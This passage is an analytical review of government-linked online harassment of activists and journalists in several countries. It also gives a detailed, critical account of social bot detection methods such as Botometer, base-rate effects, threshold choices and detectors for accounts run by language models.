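Nyst and Monaco distinguish four degrees of state responsibility. A government may carry out an attack itself, direct or coordinate others, incite them, or merely endorse and exploit what they do. Correa's broadcast was at least an endorsement.

### What software can do and what needs people

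A smear has to start from a claim people will believe, and finding one takes someone who knows the target. Accusers often choose foreign funding. Grants from the National Endowment for Democracy came up again in 2026, when the Chinese embassy in Manila used them to attack a Philippine newsroom. In Kenya, President William Ruto accused the Ford Foundation of sponsoring violence at protests, without offering evidence. When a grant is real, the target has to explain why accepting money is different from taking orders, while the accuser only has to repeat the accusation, which software can do.

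Insults work largely through volume, so automation makes them much more effective. In March 2016 the freelance journalist Andrea Noel posted a video of a man assaulting her in a Mexico City street. Motherboard reported that Alberto Escorcia's blog then recorded at least 20,000 mentions of her Twitter account in one day, or about one every four seconds. Nobody can read that many, and messages from friends are easy to miss among them. But the count covers every mention, so some were probably supportive.

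A single threat that uses personal details can intimidate an activist more than thousands of insults, because it shows that somebody has been watching. Amnesty International's *This fear, everyone is feeling it* (2025), a report on Kenya's youth protests, describes a message to an activist it calls Mariam that gave her child's name, age and class and the number plate of the school bus. Mariam moved the child to another school.

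Operators can combine bots and people. Sam Woolley, who researched political bots, told Ellerbeck that in Mexico a bot might start an exchange and a person would take over if anyone replied. Language models could now do some of that person's work, since they can write abuse that draws on the target's own posts. But a threat also has to come from somebody the target thinks could carry it out. The Chinese police operators whom OpenAI caught once posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident in the United States that the dissident's statements had broken the law, according to Taiwan News. That threat relied on the power of a real government agency, which bots could not have supplied.

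### Mass false reporting

Platforms let users report posts that break the rules. An attacker can abuse this by having many accounts report the same person, or by filing false copyright claims. These complaints are easy to automate because they are short and formulaic. The public never sees them, so the accounts that send them don't need followers or convincing profiles.

The Chinese police operation used its fake accounts to report dissidents' accounts, according to MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026). Its operators also forged US county court documents to get material taken down, though they never fully carried out this plan, according to Taiwan News.

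The best evidence that false complaints can succeed comes from Ecuador. On 10 July 2016 the journalist Bernardo Abad tweeted that Lenín Moreno, a former vice-president and likely presidential candidate, had paid no income tax the previous year. A week later Twitter blocked his account. By the end of that week it had temporarily suspended nine accounts that had posted about Moreno's taxes, according to Fundamedios, an Ecuadorian press freedom group. Moreno denied requesting any of the suspensions. Twitter restored the accounts after press freedom groups appealed.

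Fundamedios counted at least 806 complaints against 292 accounts between mid-April and mid-July 2016. Most came from Ares Rights, a Spanish company that had often filed copyright claims for Ecuadorian government agencies and politicians. The Committee to Protect Journalists could not verify the count. If the count is right, each account received fewer than three complaints on average, so the campaign did not depend on overwhelming Twitter with reports against each person. A company may not need bots or fake accounts if it knows which kind of complaint a platform will act on.

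Elsewhere, the results of mass reporting vary or are unclear. Meta rejected the great majority of the Nicaraguan troll farm's reports. In Kenya, Amnesty's interviewees described at least seven accounts that X had suspended after what they suspected was mass reporting. The accounts belonged to individuals and advocacy groups, and the reports seemed intended to suppress criticism of officials or posts about contraception and abortion. Only X could confirm who had reported the accounts, and it did not respond to Amnesty's findings.

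### Iran's #MahsaAmini protests

Mahsa Amini, aged 22, died on 16 September 2022 after Iran's morality police arrested her for breaking hijab rules. Her death set off nationwide protests. Kermani, Mahdi Soltani and colleagues (2026), in *It is not all automated and false*, studied the accounts that defended the government on Persian-language Twitter during the first two months of the protests.

More than 202 million tweets carried the Persian hashtag for her name in that period. The researchers kept those that gained more than 1,000 likes in a day, which left 78,088 tweets by 10,308 users. Five coders read the profiles, tweets and replies and classed 1,388 users as pro-regime. These users wrote 6,170 of the popular tweets, or about 8 percent.

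The coders judged that 84 percent of the pro-regime accounts were probably not part of a coordinated campaign. About 46 percent used real identities, 25 percent had partly recognisable ones, and 4 percent were fake. Elite accounts, a category separate from politicians and journalists, made up a quarter of users but wrote 53 percent of the tweets. Ordinary users made up 63 percent of users and wrote 26 percent of the tweets.

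Incivility was the most common tactic, at almost 40 percent. Government supporters replaced "life" with "debauchery" in the protesters' slogan, "Woman, life, liberty", because the two words sound alike in Persian. They called the protests a revolution of prostitutes and compared protesters to the Islamic State. Some threatened protesters with death or torture, or joked that people the police had arrested were "in the sack".

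The second most common tactic, at 23 percent, was what the researchers call "supercharging messages". These included praise for the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, boasts about missiles, and cheerful posts about everyday life. Conspiracy theories and false information each made up 8.4 percent.

The coders also classified each tweet by its apparent aim. Redirecting the debate accounted for 57.6 percent of these aims and discrediting activists for 25.9 percent. Kermani and colleagues think government supporters used insults to provoke protesters into arguing about subjects the supporters had chosen, which would waste the protesters' time and energy. China's 50-cent commentators, by contrast, avoided arguments and changed the subject. Kermani and colleagues inferred the aims from the tweets, without evidence from the people who wrote them.

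#### Does the study show that bots hardly mattered?

Kermani and colleagues conclude that automated accounts played a negligible role in suppressing the movement, but their sample cannot support that conclusion. It contains about one in every 2,600 tweets under the hashtag, and bots tend to post the kind of tweets it excludes. A network could have posted a million tweets that nobody liked without adding one to the sample. Few if any of the bot tweets in the Moscow attack of 2011 would have qualified for such a sample, because most of the bots' followers were other bots.

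The study also examined who wrote the popular tweets, but not who liked them. Liking posts is one of the simplest things a bot can do, and bots could have pushed some of these tweets above 1,000 likes.

The researchers found signs of a less visible group of accounts. When they searched for one elite user's tweet, they saw that accounts with fewer followers had repeatedly posted the same picture with the same caption, a pattern that appeared in many cases. Software could have done the copying, but so could loyal supporters or government employees.

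The finding that most accounts were uncoordinated also seems to conflict with the study's conclusion that pro-regime activity was probably highly organised. To reconcile the two, the study suggests that organisers gave people a theme and let them write their own versions, which it calls "idea astroturfing". Its main example is a wave of tweets asking others to recite Salawat, a blessing on the Prophet and his family that government supporters also use to show their strength. But religious government supporters might post the same prayer without instructions.

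The 4 percent figure for fake accounts is best treated as a minimum, because coders working from public profiles can miss a well-made fake. The coders also classed 18 percent of the accounts as suspicious, meaning the accounts might be attempts to infiltrate the opposition.

The study shows that the pro-government voices with the most visible support were mostly recognisable people, or appeared to be. If platforms had removed only bots and fake accounts, most of this abuse would have remained.

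### Threats and smears in Mexico

The attack on Andrea Noel seems to have involved both bots and people. Many of the accounts had few followers and no photograph, and could not keep up a conversation. But some messages included her location and pictures of armed men. She left Mexico City after somebody shone a laser through her window onto her forehead. Nobody has publicly identified who was behind the abusive accounts or the laser, and Motherboard did not link the attack to the government in its report.

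Escorcia told Motherboard that he received death threats almost every time he published an analysis of bots. Someone attacked him in the street, and the police took half an hour to respond to the panic button the government had given him. Later somebody repeatedly rang his doorbell in the middle of the night.

Fake accounts can also smear a whole movement by appearing to belong to it. In January 2017 Mexicans protested against a 20 percent rise in petrol prices. A hashtag that meant "loot a Walmart" then spread alongside the protest's own. Escorcia's blog reported that nearly 500 fake users had tweeted it, most of them apparently from two districts of northern Mexico City. Some looting occurred, though less than the hashtag's popularity suggested. Researchers at Signa Lab, a university laboratory in Guadalajara, concluded that the hashtag had helped cause panic and turned people against the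 protesters.

Government supporters clearly stood to gain from that result, but Signa Lab also linked the hashtag to Legion Holk, an online group that had allegedly celebrated a school shooting. Its members may have wanted to cause chaos for their own amusement.

The evidence of state involvement is stronger for a campaign against journalists. ARTICLE 19's *State news agency of Mexico coordinated harassment against journalists* summarises an investigation by the free-speech organisation and Signa Lab into Notimex, the state news agency. Interviews with current and former staff and an analysis of Twitter data suggested that the agency's director had coordinated attacks on critical journalists and former employees. The former staff may have had grievances, but the investigation did not rely on their accounts alone.

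### Accusations of communism in the Philippines

Officials in the Philippines and their supporters often accuse activists, journalists and politicians of belonging to or supporting a Maoist insurgency that has continued since 1969. Filipinos call this red-tagging. It often precedes harassment or violence, so the accusation can also be a threat.

Fake accounts have been used to discredit and threaten activists for years. In September 2020, Facebook removed 31 pages and 77 accounts that it linked to people affiliated with the Philippine military, according to DFRLab's *Facebook removes inauthentic assets linked to the Philippine military* (2020). The pages and accounts had accused critics of President Rodrigo Duterte of being communists, a practice known as red-tagging.

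DFRLab's *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign, target the same Philippine Facebook* (2026) describes a newer network that targeted 27 Facebook pages belonging to student groups, unions, women's organisations and left-wing parties. Fake accounts filled the comments under activists' posts with identical text and AI-generated pictures that linked the groups to the country's insurgency. The attacks intensified after 19 April 2026, when the army killed two university students in a clash with rebels. The army called the students combatants, while student groups said they were civilians.

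The same accounts promoted six pages created between late February and late April 2026. Several pages were named after their targets, such as "UPLB Perspective Exposed", which refers to a student newspaper. The accounts' repeated text suggests that they were coordinated, though not necessarily run by software.

DFRLab has moderate confidence that the network was connected to the army's 2nd Civil-Military Operations Battalion or people close to it. A page for one of the battalion's companies followed two of the network's pages that each had fewer than 200 followers. Another company's page was among only 35 followers of an account in a related network. Some accounts that engaged with the network displayed military uniforms or listed the army or the battalion as their employer, though anyone can invent such details. DFRLab could not rule out that enthusiastic supporters or a private contractor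 ran the network, and it did not find that the army as an institution had ordered it.

The Chinese network Spamouflage also commented on the same pages. DFRLab identified 50 of its accounts, which mostly attacked President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. and supported his rival, Vice-President Sara Duterte. The network did not oppose the activists and sometimes shared their posts, but its comments pushed discussion of the students' deaths towards corruption and national politics. Every visible comment under one student group's post came from one of the two networks.

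#### The attack on PCIJ

On 21 February 2026, the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ) released a video version of its guide to recognising pro-China propaganda. Within days, the Chinese embassy in Manila used Facebook to call PCIJ a "tool" of the United States, citing its grants from the National Endowment for Democracy.

The embassy published its post just before midnight on 25 February. Well-known pro-Duterte influencers shared it within minutes, and within two hours 107 accounts with a combined following of nearly 3 million had done so. These real people with large audiences gave the accusation most of its early reach.

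Fake accounts may have made the accusation look more popular than it was. Analysts at Democracy.Net.PH examined more than 640 accounts and rated 219, about a third, as having a medium to high likelihood of being inauthentic. These accounts made up 21 to 35 percent of commenters, depending on the post, compared with 9 to 25 percent of people who shared the posts. Some posted around the clock or at one-minute intervals, which suggests bots or people working shifts.

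The evidence is limited because PCIJ was investigating an attack on itself, and because the ratings are estimates based on signs such as odd usernames and missing family photographs. Of the 128 accounts rated most suspicious, just over 20 had commented against the embassy, so some may have been real people whose profiles looked odd. PCIJ showed that the embassy started the attack and that others spread it, but not who controlled the suspicious accounts.

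### Kenya's youth protests of 2024 and 2025

In June 2024 young Kenyans began protesting against a bill that would have raised taxes on everyday goods and services. Amnesty estimates that the security forces' response to the protests since then has led to at least 128 killings, 83 enforced disappearances and 3,000 arbitrary arrests. This violence made threats easy to believe, even those that might look like empty abuse in a safer country.

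Amnesty interviewed 31 activists aged 18 to 28, and nine said they had received violent threats in private messages during the 2024 protests. Five described threatening phone calls. Two activists who were later forcibly disappeared had received calls warning that this might happen.

On the morning of 8 July 2024, about 200 X accounts posted more than 3,000 tweets that portrayed Kenya's tax protests as a plot by gay Kenyans against family values, according to an analysis by the data journalist Linda Ngari that Amnesty cites. Many posts carried AI-generated pictures of same-sex couples kissing at protests. Homosexual acts are illegal in Kenya, so the smear endangered people who had nothing to do with the protests.

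A paid operator whom Amnesty calls John said that in such campaigns about 20 people, each with a dozen or more accounts, could post up to 3,000 tweets in a morning. At 12 accounts each, they would have 240 accounts posting about 12 tweets apiece, close to the pattern Ngari found. John denied taking part in that campaign, but his description suggests that it would have needed only about 20 people and no bots. He also said that a government contact chose his network's messages. Amnesty's main evidence for this is his word and the fact that similar accounts regularly promoted pro-government hashtags.

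Hanifa Adan, who raised money for victims of the violence, was a frequent target. After she appeared in a BBC documentary about the shooting of protesters, a campaign in April 2025 called her and others "toxic" and "commercial" activists. Some posts showed her as a snake in a headscarf. Accounts repeated the same or similar posts dozens of times within minutes, and some advertised in their profiles that they were for hire. A campaign that June accused Amnesty itself of paying for protests. Amnesty therefore has a stake in the subject, although many of the posts it describes were public.

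The claim that activists are paid also damages the movement. Joseph, 24, told Amnesty that people asked why they should march beside someone who would collect money at the end of the day. In Kuran's terms, the smear lowers people's estimate of how many others sincerely support the opposition, even if they can see a large crowd.

### What targets do

All 31 of Amnesty's young interviewees had changed how they posted. Some chose their subjects and words more carefully, and a feminist activist in Kisumu left Instagram. Three people left their homes for days or weeks after calls from people they believed to be police or security officials. At least three said friends had distanced themselves, and one said her landlord had asked her to move out. Adan quit her job in 2024, overwhelmed by the attacks, but kept campaigning.

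These testimonies do not show how much of the effect came from online abuse and how much from the killings and abductions. A 23-year-old TikTok commentator blamed falling numbers of protesters on fear, and pointed to the abductions of outspoken critics. Amnesty also spoke to people who were still willing to discuss their activism, so its interviews probably leave out those who had given up completely.

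Escorcia told Motherboard in February 2017 that many Mexicans who received threats stopped posting criticism and going to protests, and that some stopped going outside. At the time, he was planning to leave the country indefinitely. Noel moved to Tijuana but continued to work as a journalist, use Twitter and criticise sexual harassment.

Some targets try to protect themselves without leaving social media. Activist pages in the Philippines restricted comments to long-term followers, but DFRLab found that fake accounts got round this by liking the pages first. Volunteers at a feminist centre in Nairobi had some success discouraging harassers by answering with facts and asking supporters to join in. Journalists in Ecuador republished posts of theirs that had disappeared.

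Several of the Kenyans thought a large following could protect them, because they believed public anger had forced the release of well-known people who had disappeared. By that reasoning, an activist who goes quiet may become less of a target but also easier to harm unnoticed.

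## Detecting automated accounts

In several of the cases above, it remains unclear whether software or people ran the accounts. A platform can often find out from its registration and login records, which researchers used to identify the Moscow bots of 2011. Outsiders can usually see only an account's public profile and posts.

Some researchers use rules of thumb, such as counting every account that posts more than 50 times a day as a bot. Such rules are easy to apply, but they misclassify people who post a lot. People can judge an account better by reading its history, but nobody can do this for millions of accounts, as Yang, Varol and colleagues point out in *Social Bots* (2023). Most researchers therefore use a supervised detector, a program that learns from accounts already labeled as bots or humans.

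### How a supervised detector works

The best-known detector is Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University released in May 2014 as BotOrNot. Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016), in *BotOrNot*, describe an early version. It worked in five steps:

1. Labels: The developers started from a list of bots that another team had compiled, and from a set of ordinary accounts. For each account they downloaded up to 200 of its recent tweets and up to 100 tweets that mentioned it. This gave them about 15,000 bots, 16,000 human accounts and 5.6 million tweets.
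2. Features: Software turned each account into more than 1,000 numbers. Some came from the profile, such as the date the account was created, and some from timing, such as the gaps between tweets. Others described the account's contacts, who retweeted and mentioned whom, the kinds of words in the tweets and the emotions they expressed.
3. Training: A program built a "random forest", which is a large collection of decision trees. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, for example whether an account follows 20 times as many people as follow it. The program chose the questions that best separated the labelled bots from the labelled humans, and varied the data so that the trees differed.
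4. Score: A new account goes through every tree. If 63 trees out of 100 classify it as a bot, its bot score is 0.63.
5. Threshold: The researcher chooses a cut-off, often 0.5, and counts every account above it as a bot.

To test the detector, the developers trained it on nine tenths of the labelled accounts, scored the remaining tenth, and repeated this for each tenth. It reached an AUC ("area under the curve") of 0.95, which means that a randomly chosen bot had a 95% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen human. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would reach 1.

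Davis and colleagues warned that 0.95 probably overstated the detector's accuracy, because the labelled accounts were already several years old. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) reports that the team that compiled the list had called the accounts "content polluters" and had not claimed that they were automated. A detector trained on such a list may learn to recognise spam, whether software or a person posts it.

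### What a bot score means

A Botometer score of 0.63 means that 63 percent of its decision trees voted "bot", according to Yang and colleagues, who include Botometer's developers. Many users thought it meant that the account had a 63 percent chance of being a bot, so the developers began to show scores on a scale from 0 to 5.

They also added a true probability, the "complete automation probability", which they calculate with Bayes' theorem:

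P(bot | score) = P(bot) × P(score | bot) / P(score)

P(bot) is the base rate, the share of all accounts that are bots. P(score | bot) is the share of bots with a given score, and P(score) is the share of all accounts with that score. Suppose a certain score is four times as common among bots as among humans. If half of all accounts are bots, an account with that score has an 80 percent chance of being a bot. The chance falls to 41 percent if the base rate is 15 percent, and to 17 percent if it is 5 percent.

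The developers set the base rate at 15 percent, the top of an earlier estimate that 9 to 15 percent of active Twitter accounts were bots. The result is therefore too high when a conversation has few bots and too low when it has many. Gallwitz and Kreil add that the 15 percent figure came from an earlier version of Botometer, and that nobody had checked those results by hand.

### The base-rate problem

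Two measures describe how well a detector works at a given threshold. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots. Recall is the share of bots that the detector flags.

If 50 of 1,000 accounts under a protest hashtag are bots, a detector that catches 80 percent of bots and wrongly flags 10 percent of people will flag 40 bots and 95 people. Only about 30 percent of the flagged accounts are bots. The detector flags 13.5 percent of all accounts, so a report that gave this figure as the share of bots would exaggerate the true share, 5 percent, almost threefold. The table repeats the calculation for the same detector with other shares of bots.

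| Bots per 1,000 accounts | Bots flagged | People flagged | Share of all accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 10.7% | 7% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 13.5% | 30% |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 24% | 67% |
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 45% | 89% |

The general formula, with base rate b, recall r and a share f of people wrongly flagged, is:

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The detector's flags are therefore most reliable when bots are numerous. In the Moscow attack, bots made up about 55 percent of the accounts, so more than 90 percent of the accounts flagged by this imaginary detector would have been bots. When a movement faces few bots, most flagged accounts belong to its supporters or other ordinary users. If 5 percent of a hashtag's 20,000 users were bots, a platform that suspended every flagged account would remove 800 bots and 1,900 people.

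Researchers can work backwards from the share of accounts flagged, q, to the true share of bots:

b = (q − f) / (r − f)

Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of bots and wrongly flags 10 percent of people. If it flags 13.5 percent of the accounts in a sample, the estimated share of bots is 5 percent. This estimate is very sensitive to the rate at which the detector wrongly flags people. If that rate is really 8 percent, the share of bots is 7.6 percent, and if it is 13 percent, the share is 0.7 percent. For the same reason, the share of accounts that BotOrNot flagged under #YaMeCanse cannot show how many bots took part.

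### A detector built for Russian politics

One remedy is to build a detector for the particular conversation and set a high threshold for flagging accounts. Stukal and colleagues did this for the study of pro-government bots in Russia described earlier. To produce the labels, more than 50 Russian undergraduates spent 15 weeks examining political posts, according to Washington Square News' *NYU Researchers Make Breakthrough in Russian Bot Detection* (2018). Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues (2019) wrote in a later memo that the labelled set contained over 1,000 accounts.

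The method draws ten random samples from the labelled accounts and trains four classifiers on each: a form of logistic regression, a support vector machine and two that combine many weak classifiers by "boosting". For each sample, an account counts as a bot only if all four classifiers label it one. The final label is the majority result across the ten samples.

Requiring all four classifiers to agree greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose each one catches 80 percent of bots, wrongly flags 10 percent of people and errs independently of the others. All four would then flag 41 percent of the bots (0.8⁴) but only 0.01 percent of the people (0.1⁴). Among 1,000 accounts with 50 bots, they would flag about 20 bots and almost certainly no people. Compared with a single classifier, precision rises from 30 percent to nearly 100, while recall falls by half.

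Real classifiers trained on the same accounts tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual gain must be smaller. The majority vote addresses a different problem by removing accounts that the classifiers flag only because of which labelled accounts happened to be in one sample.

This trade-off suited the researchers' question, which was how bots reacted to protests. People misclassified as bots would have added their own reactions to the data, while missing some bots mainly makes the totals too low and leaves out the most sophisticated bots.

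Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues (2017) reported in *Detecting Bots on Russian Political Twitter* that the software used to post was among the best clues that an account was automated. A general detector trained on English-language spam could not learn which posting programs Russian operators favoured. Even with its strict voting rule, their method flagged around half of the accounts that regularly tweeted about Russian politics as bots.

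### Choosing a threshold

Most studies use a general detector and choose their own threshold, which varies widely. *Red Bots Do It Better* (2019) lowered Botometer's threshold to 0.3, partly because bots were becoming more sophisticated. Pew Research Center's *Bots in the Twittersphere* used 0.43, and Keller and Klinger used 0.76 in their study of German political parties' followers. For BotHunter, a separate detector from Carnegie Mellon University, Ng, Robertson and Carley recommend 0.70 in *On the Stability of BotHunter Scores* (2021).

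The threshold for counting an account as a bot can decide a study's conclusion. *Botometer 101* (2022), a guide for social scientists to the Botometer detection tool, includes a comparison in which thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 give opposite results. Gallwitz and Kreil found that 67 percent of the German parties' followers counted as "bots" at 0.5 and 52 percent at 0.76.

Critics argue that counting bots by setting a threshold is circular. To set the threshold properly, a researcher needs to know how common bots are, which is what the study is trying to find out. A researcher who expects many bots will choose a low threshold and find many.

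Checking a random sample of accounts by hand gives separate estimates of how many bots the detector catches and how many people it wrongly flags. Pew did a similar check and chose a cutoff score of 0.43 because it was the most accurate on 206 accounts that a third party had coded. But if bots are rare, a sample that small contains few of them, so the estimate of how many the detector catches will be rough.

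Yang and colleagues prefer to avoid thresholds. They suggest comparing the distribution of scores in the group of interest with that of a baseline group, for example the accounts under a protest hashtag and those under a sports hashtag. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, advise against this too, because they found different distributions even between two groups of only human accounts.

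### The dispute over Botometer's accuracy

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested Botometer on accounts that should have been easy to classify. The human accounts included those of members of the German parliament and the US Congress. The bots were mostly creative projects that openly described themselves as bots. The researchers also used a labelled set of accounts from Botometer's developers. They collected scores for 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019.

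Botometer separated American politicians from bots well, with an AUC of 0.93, but its AUC was only 0.77 for German politicians and the same bots. When the accounts were resampled so that 15 percent were bots, Keller and Klinger's threshold of 0.76 gave a precision of 59 percent and a recall of about 20 percent across all accounts. For German politicians and bots, precision was 24 percent and recall about 10 percent, so about three out of four flagged accounts belonged to politicians.

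Botometer's low recall may not apply to bots that attack protests, because they may resemble the spam it was trained on more closely than accounts that post computer-generated poems do. The false alarms are harder to dismiss. The researchers examined 27 politicians' accounts with scores above 0.76 and found possible automation in only one, whose owner had linked her Facebook page to Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive.

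Gallwitz and Kreil examined accounts that published studies would count as bots. They repeated Keller and Klinger's analysis of the German parties' followers in 2019 and found that 270,572 of 521,991 accounts scored above the threshold for being counted as bots. They checked 109 of these, taken at even intervals from the list, and judged none to be a bot. More than a fifth of the 109 had tweeted only once, and several others had shared a result from a mobile game.

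They also obtained the list of supposed bots from Dunn and colleagues' study of vaccine tweets, and cited two other teams that had checked Botometer's results by hand.

| Accounts studied | Flagged accounts checked | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of German parties | 109 | 0 |
| Accounts that tweeted about vaccines, 2017–2019 | 121 | 5 |
| Accounts in the debate on wearing masks | 29 | 0 |
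| Accounts that expressed views on vaccines during the pandemic | 68 | 1 |

Only six of the 327 accounts in these checks were automated, and the five in the vaccine study were harmless. One, for example, forwarded job advertisements. Many of the people flagged in that study were doctors and scientists using their real names.

Gallwitz and Kreil conclude from this that the whole field is "fundamentally flawed" and that they have yet to see a credible example of a malicious social bot. Their evidence doesn't support so broad a conclusion. Finding no bots among 109 flagged accounts is compatible with a true share of nearly 3 percent, or more than 7,000 accounts in that list. They did not check accounts with low scores, where sophisticated bots would be. Both samples also come from settings where bots were probably rare, so the low base rate alone would produce many false alarms. The bots in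 the Moscow attack are also a credible example of malicious ones.

Their narrower conclusion, that the number of accounts with high Botometer scores is not a reliable count of bots, is well supported. This matters for protest research because Botometer tends to mistake some of the people most active in protests for bots. When Gallwitz and Kreil tested groups of known people in 2019, Botometer flagged 18 percent of Reuters journalists and 22 percent of UN Women staff.

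### Simple rules and old datasets

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, asked why detectors with nearly perfect test results do badly in practice. They built decision trees with at most four levels of questions from the labelled datasets that researchers use to train and compare detectors. On most of the datasets, these small trees did almost as well as the best published model.

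In one popular dataset, checking whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" was enough to classify 98 percent of accounts correctly. The people in that dataset had come from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters, whose researchers had contacted users who tweeted about earthquakes. A detector could therefore score almost perfectly by learning how the researchers had found their volunteers. In another dataset, checking whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82 percent accuracy, because the researchers who built the dataset had automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

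Bot detectors often do little better than guessing on accounts from datasets they were not trained on. Hays and colleagues trained a random forest on nine of ten datasets, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this with each dataset left out in turn. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of humans classified correctly, on which guessing scores 0.5. The detector scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on six of the ten datasets. It did clearly better mainly where the datasets shared accounts or came from the same research group.

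A detector's performance on a new protest is hard to predict because the bots will come from a different supplier and the human users from a different country, and both may be unlike any accounts in the training data.

### The developers' replies

Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) answered both sets of critics in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. The group has a stake in the dispute because it includes a developer of Botometer and the creator of the "earthquake" dataset.

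The first objection to Gallwitz and Kreil's findings is that they used a narrower definition of a bot than Botometer's developers, who include partly automated accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil labelled as human some accounts that automatically posted news headlines or copied posts from other apps. Testing a detector against a different definition inflates its errors. The objection is fair for borderline accounts, but it cannot explain most of the errors, because Gallwitz and Kreil found no sign of automation in 116 of the 121 accounts from the vaccine study.

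Cresci and colleagues also say that politicians and other public figures make poor test cases, because media teams often run their accounts. But the same study checked ordinary users and found errors there too.

Yang and colleagues reply to Hays and colleagues that a tiny decision tree trained on one dataset will naturally beat a general detector on that dataset, and that this is weak evidence about the general detector. They add that Hays and colleagues tested only supervised detectors, although other methods need no labels and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Both objections limit how far the results extend, but neither challenges the finding that detectors transfer badly from one dataset to another, which Yang and colleagues also report in their own tests.

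The two sides largely agree on what researchers should do. Cresci and colleagues recommend always checking a sample of results by hand, and Yang and colleagues say the best solution is to label accounts from the conversation under study, as the Russian team did. They still disagree about whether a general detector is useful to researchers who cannot do this.

The developers also rebuilt Botometer for version 4, which has a separate random forest for each kind of bot, such as spambots and fake followers, and another for humans. Suppose the spambot forest gives an account 0.3, the fake-follower forest gives it 0.8 and the human forest gives it a bot score of 0.4. The program converts the last figure to a human score of 0.6 and chooses the highest of the three, so it classifies the account as a fake follower. The new design makes the score easier to interpret, and Yang and colleagues report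 that it improved accuracy on unfamiliar accounts.

Hays and colleagues doubt that training separate classifiers for different kinds of bots goes far enough. They found that simple rules could tell which dataset a bot came from even when the bots were supposedly of the same kind, so a detector trained on one set of spambots may not recognise another. Botometer's developers had also added the politicians and bots from Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's study to version 4's training data. This should help the tool classify similar accounts, but those used in training can no longer serve as an independent test.

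### Other languages

Botometer gives each account two scores. The English score uses all its features, including those that measure English words and emotions, while the language-independent score leaves out the language features. When Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested the scores on German politicians and German-language bots, the English score had an AUC of 0.68 and the language-independent score had an AUC of 0.76.

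Even without its language features, Botometer works less well on German accounts than on American ones. People in different countries may also differ in how often they post, how many people they follow and how long they leave an account idle, so a detector trained on one group can mistake another group's habits for automation. In many of the protests in the earlier sections, people posted in Persian, Thai, Indonesian or Spanish, and the German results are a reason not to assume that Botometer works equally well on those accounts.

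### Scoring accounts years after the event

Researchers often study a protest long after it ends, but Botometer's standard versions downloaded an account's latest 200 tweets when queried, so they measured its activity at the time of the study. Stukal and colleagues cited this as one reason for building their own detector, which works on stored tweets and which they could train separately for different periods.

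Scoring accounts late causes errors in both directions. Botometer tends to give inactive accounts high scores, so a protester who stopped tweeting after a crackdown may look like a bot. Real bots may also have disappeared by then. Twitter had suspended most of the Moscow bots by the time researchers analysed the attack, so Botometer could have scored only the few that remained.

An account's bot score can change within weeks. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked scores daily for three months, and 27 percent of the English-language bots scored above 0.76 on some days and below it on others, as did 7 percent of German politicians and 0.6 percent of American ones. A study that collects all its scores in one week may therefore identify different bots than a study of the same accounts a month later.

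BotometerLite, a simpler version, solved part of this problem. It uses only profile information, such as the number of followers and tweets. Twitter attached a copy of the profile to every tweet that researchers collected, so an archive of tweets includes each profile as it was at the time. BotometerLite could also check 8.6 million accounts a day. Twitter's limits allowed the standard Botometer to check only 43,200 a day with one access key, so a million accounts would have taken more than three weeks. BotometerLite was somewhat less accurate because it ignored what accounts posted and when.

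In 2023 X ended free access to its data, and the original Botometer could no longer fetch accounts to score. Its successor, Botometer X, is mainly an archive. It returns scores that BotometerLite calculated from data collected before June 2023, according to *Botometer X Python API*, documentation from OSoMe, the research group that runs the tool. Users can also calculate new scores from data they supply, according to Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api*.

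Botometer's archive can still help with older protests, provided an account behaved the same way during the protest as when Botometer scored it. The archive does not cover accounts created since June 2023, which include nearly all the suspicious accounts that promoted Azerbaijan's climate summit in 2024.

### Detectors that use networks and language models

Newer detectors also look at who an account is connected to. Many use a graph neural network, which treats accounts as points and links such as follows as lines between them. Each account starts with a list of numbers that describes its profile and posts. The network then updates the list for every account at once:

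new description = f(A × own description + B × average of neighbours' descriptions)

Training sets the weights A and B, and f is a simple function that lets the network learn more complicated patterns. After one round, an account's description reflects the accounts it is linked to, and after two it also reflects their contacts. A final step turns the description into a bot score.

Examining an account's connections should work well against networks like the one in Moscow, where most of the bots' followers were other bots, even if each profile looked plausible on its own. It should work much less well against the stolen Bluesky accounts, which came with their owners' genuine followers.

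Graph-based detectors, like older ones, are tested on data that a simple rule can classify almost as well. Hays and colleagues compared a graph neural network with a rule that checked only whether an account was verified. The network classified about 87 percent of accounts correctly, and the rule 82 percent. The network learned something from the connections between accounts, but Twitter's verification label alone was enough for most of its accuracy.

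Language models can also detect bots. Researchers usually take a model already trained on large amounts of text and train it further on the posts of labelled accounts, so that it learns to output "bot" or "human". Such a model can use meaning and context, which counts of adjectives miss. LMBot, one of the detectors that *TRACE-Bot* (2026) used for comparison, also trains its language model with knowledge drawn from the network of accounts. A model that has absorbed some of this knowledge could help outside researchers, because follower lists are slow to collect.

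Misleading labels can affect even detectors that analyze text well. The best published model for the "earthquake" dataset, a neural network that analyzed tweets, was almost perfect, but the one-question rule came within about two percentage points of it.

### Accounts run by language models

Accounts run by language models lack many of the clues that expose simple scripts, but they can still leave traces in their timing, their profiles and which users they reply to.

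*TRACE-Bot* describes a detector for accounts run by language models, which combines patterns in an account's text and behaviour, including signs of AI-generated content. The paper reports that it outperformed 11 other detectors, ranging from traditional machine learning to graph neural networks and language models, on two datasets of such accounts. One of the datasets, BotSim-24, comes from a simulation, so good results on it may partly reflect patterns that don't appear in accounts run by real operators.

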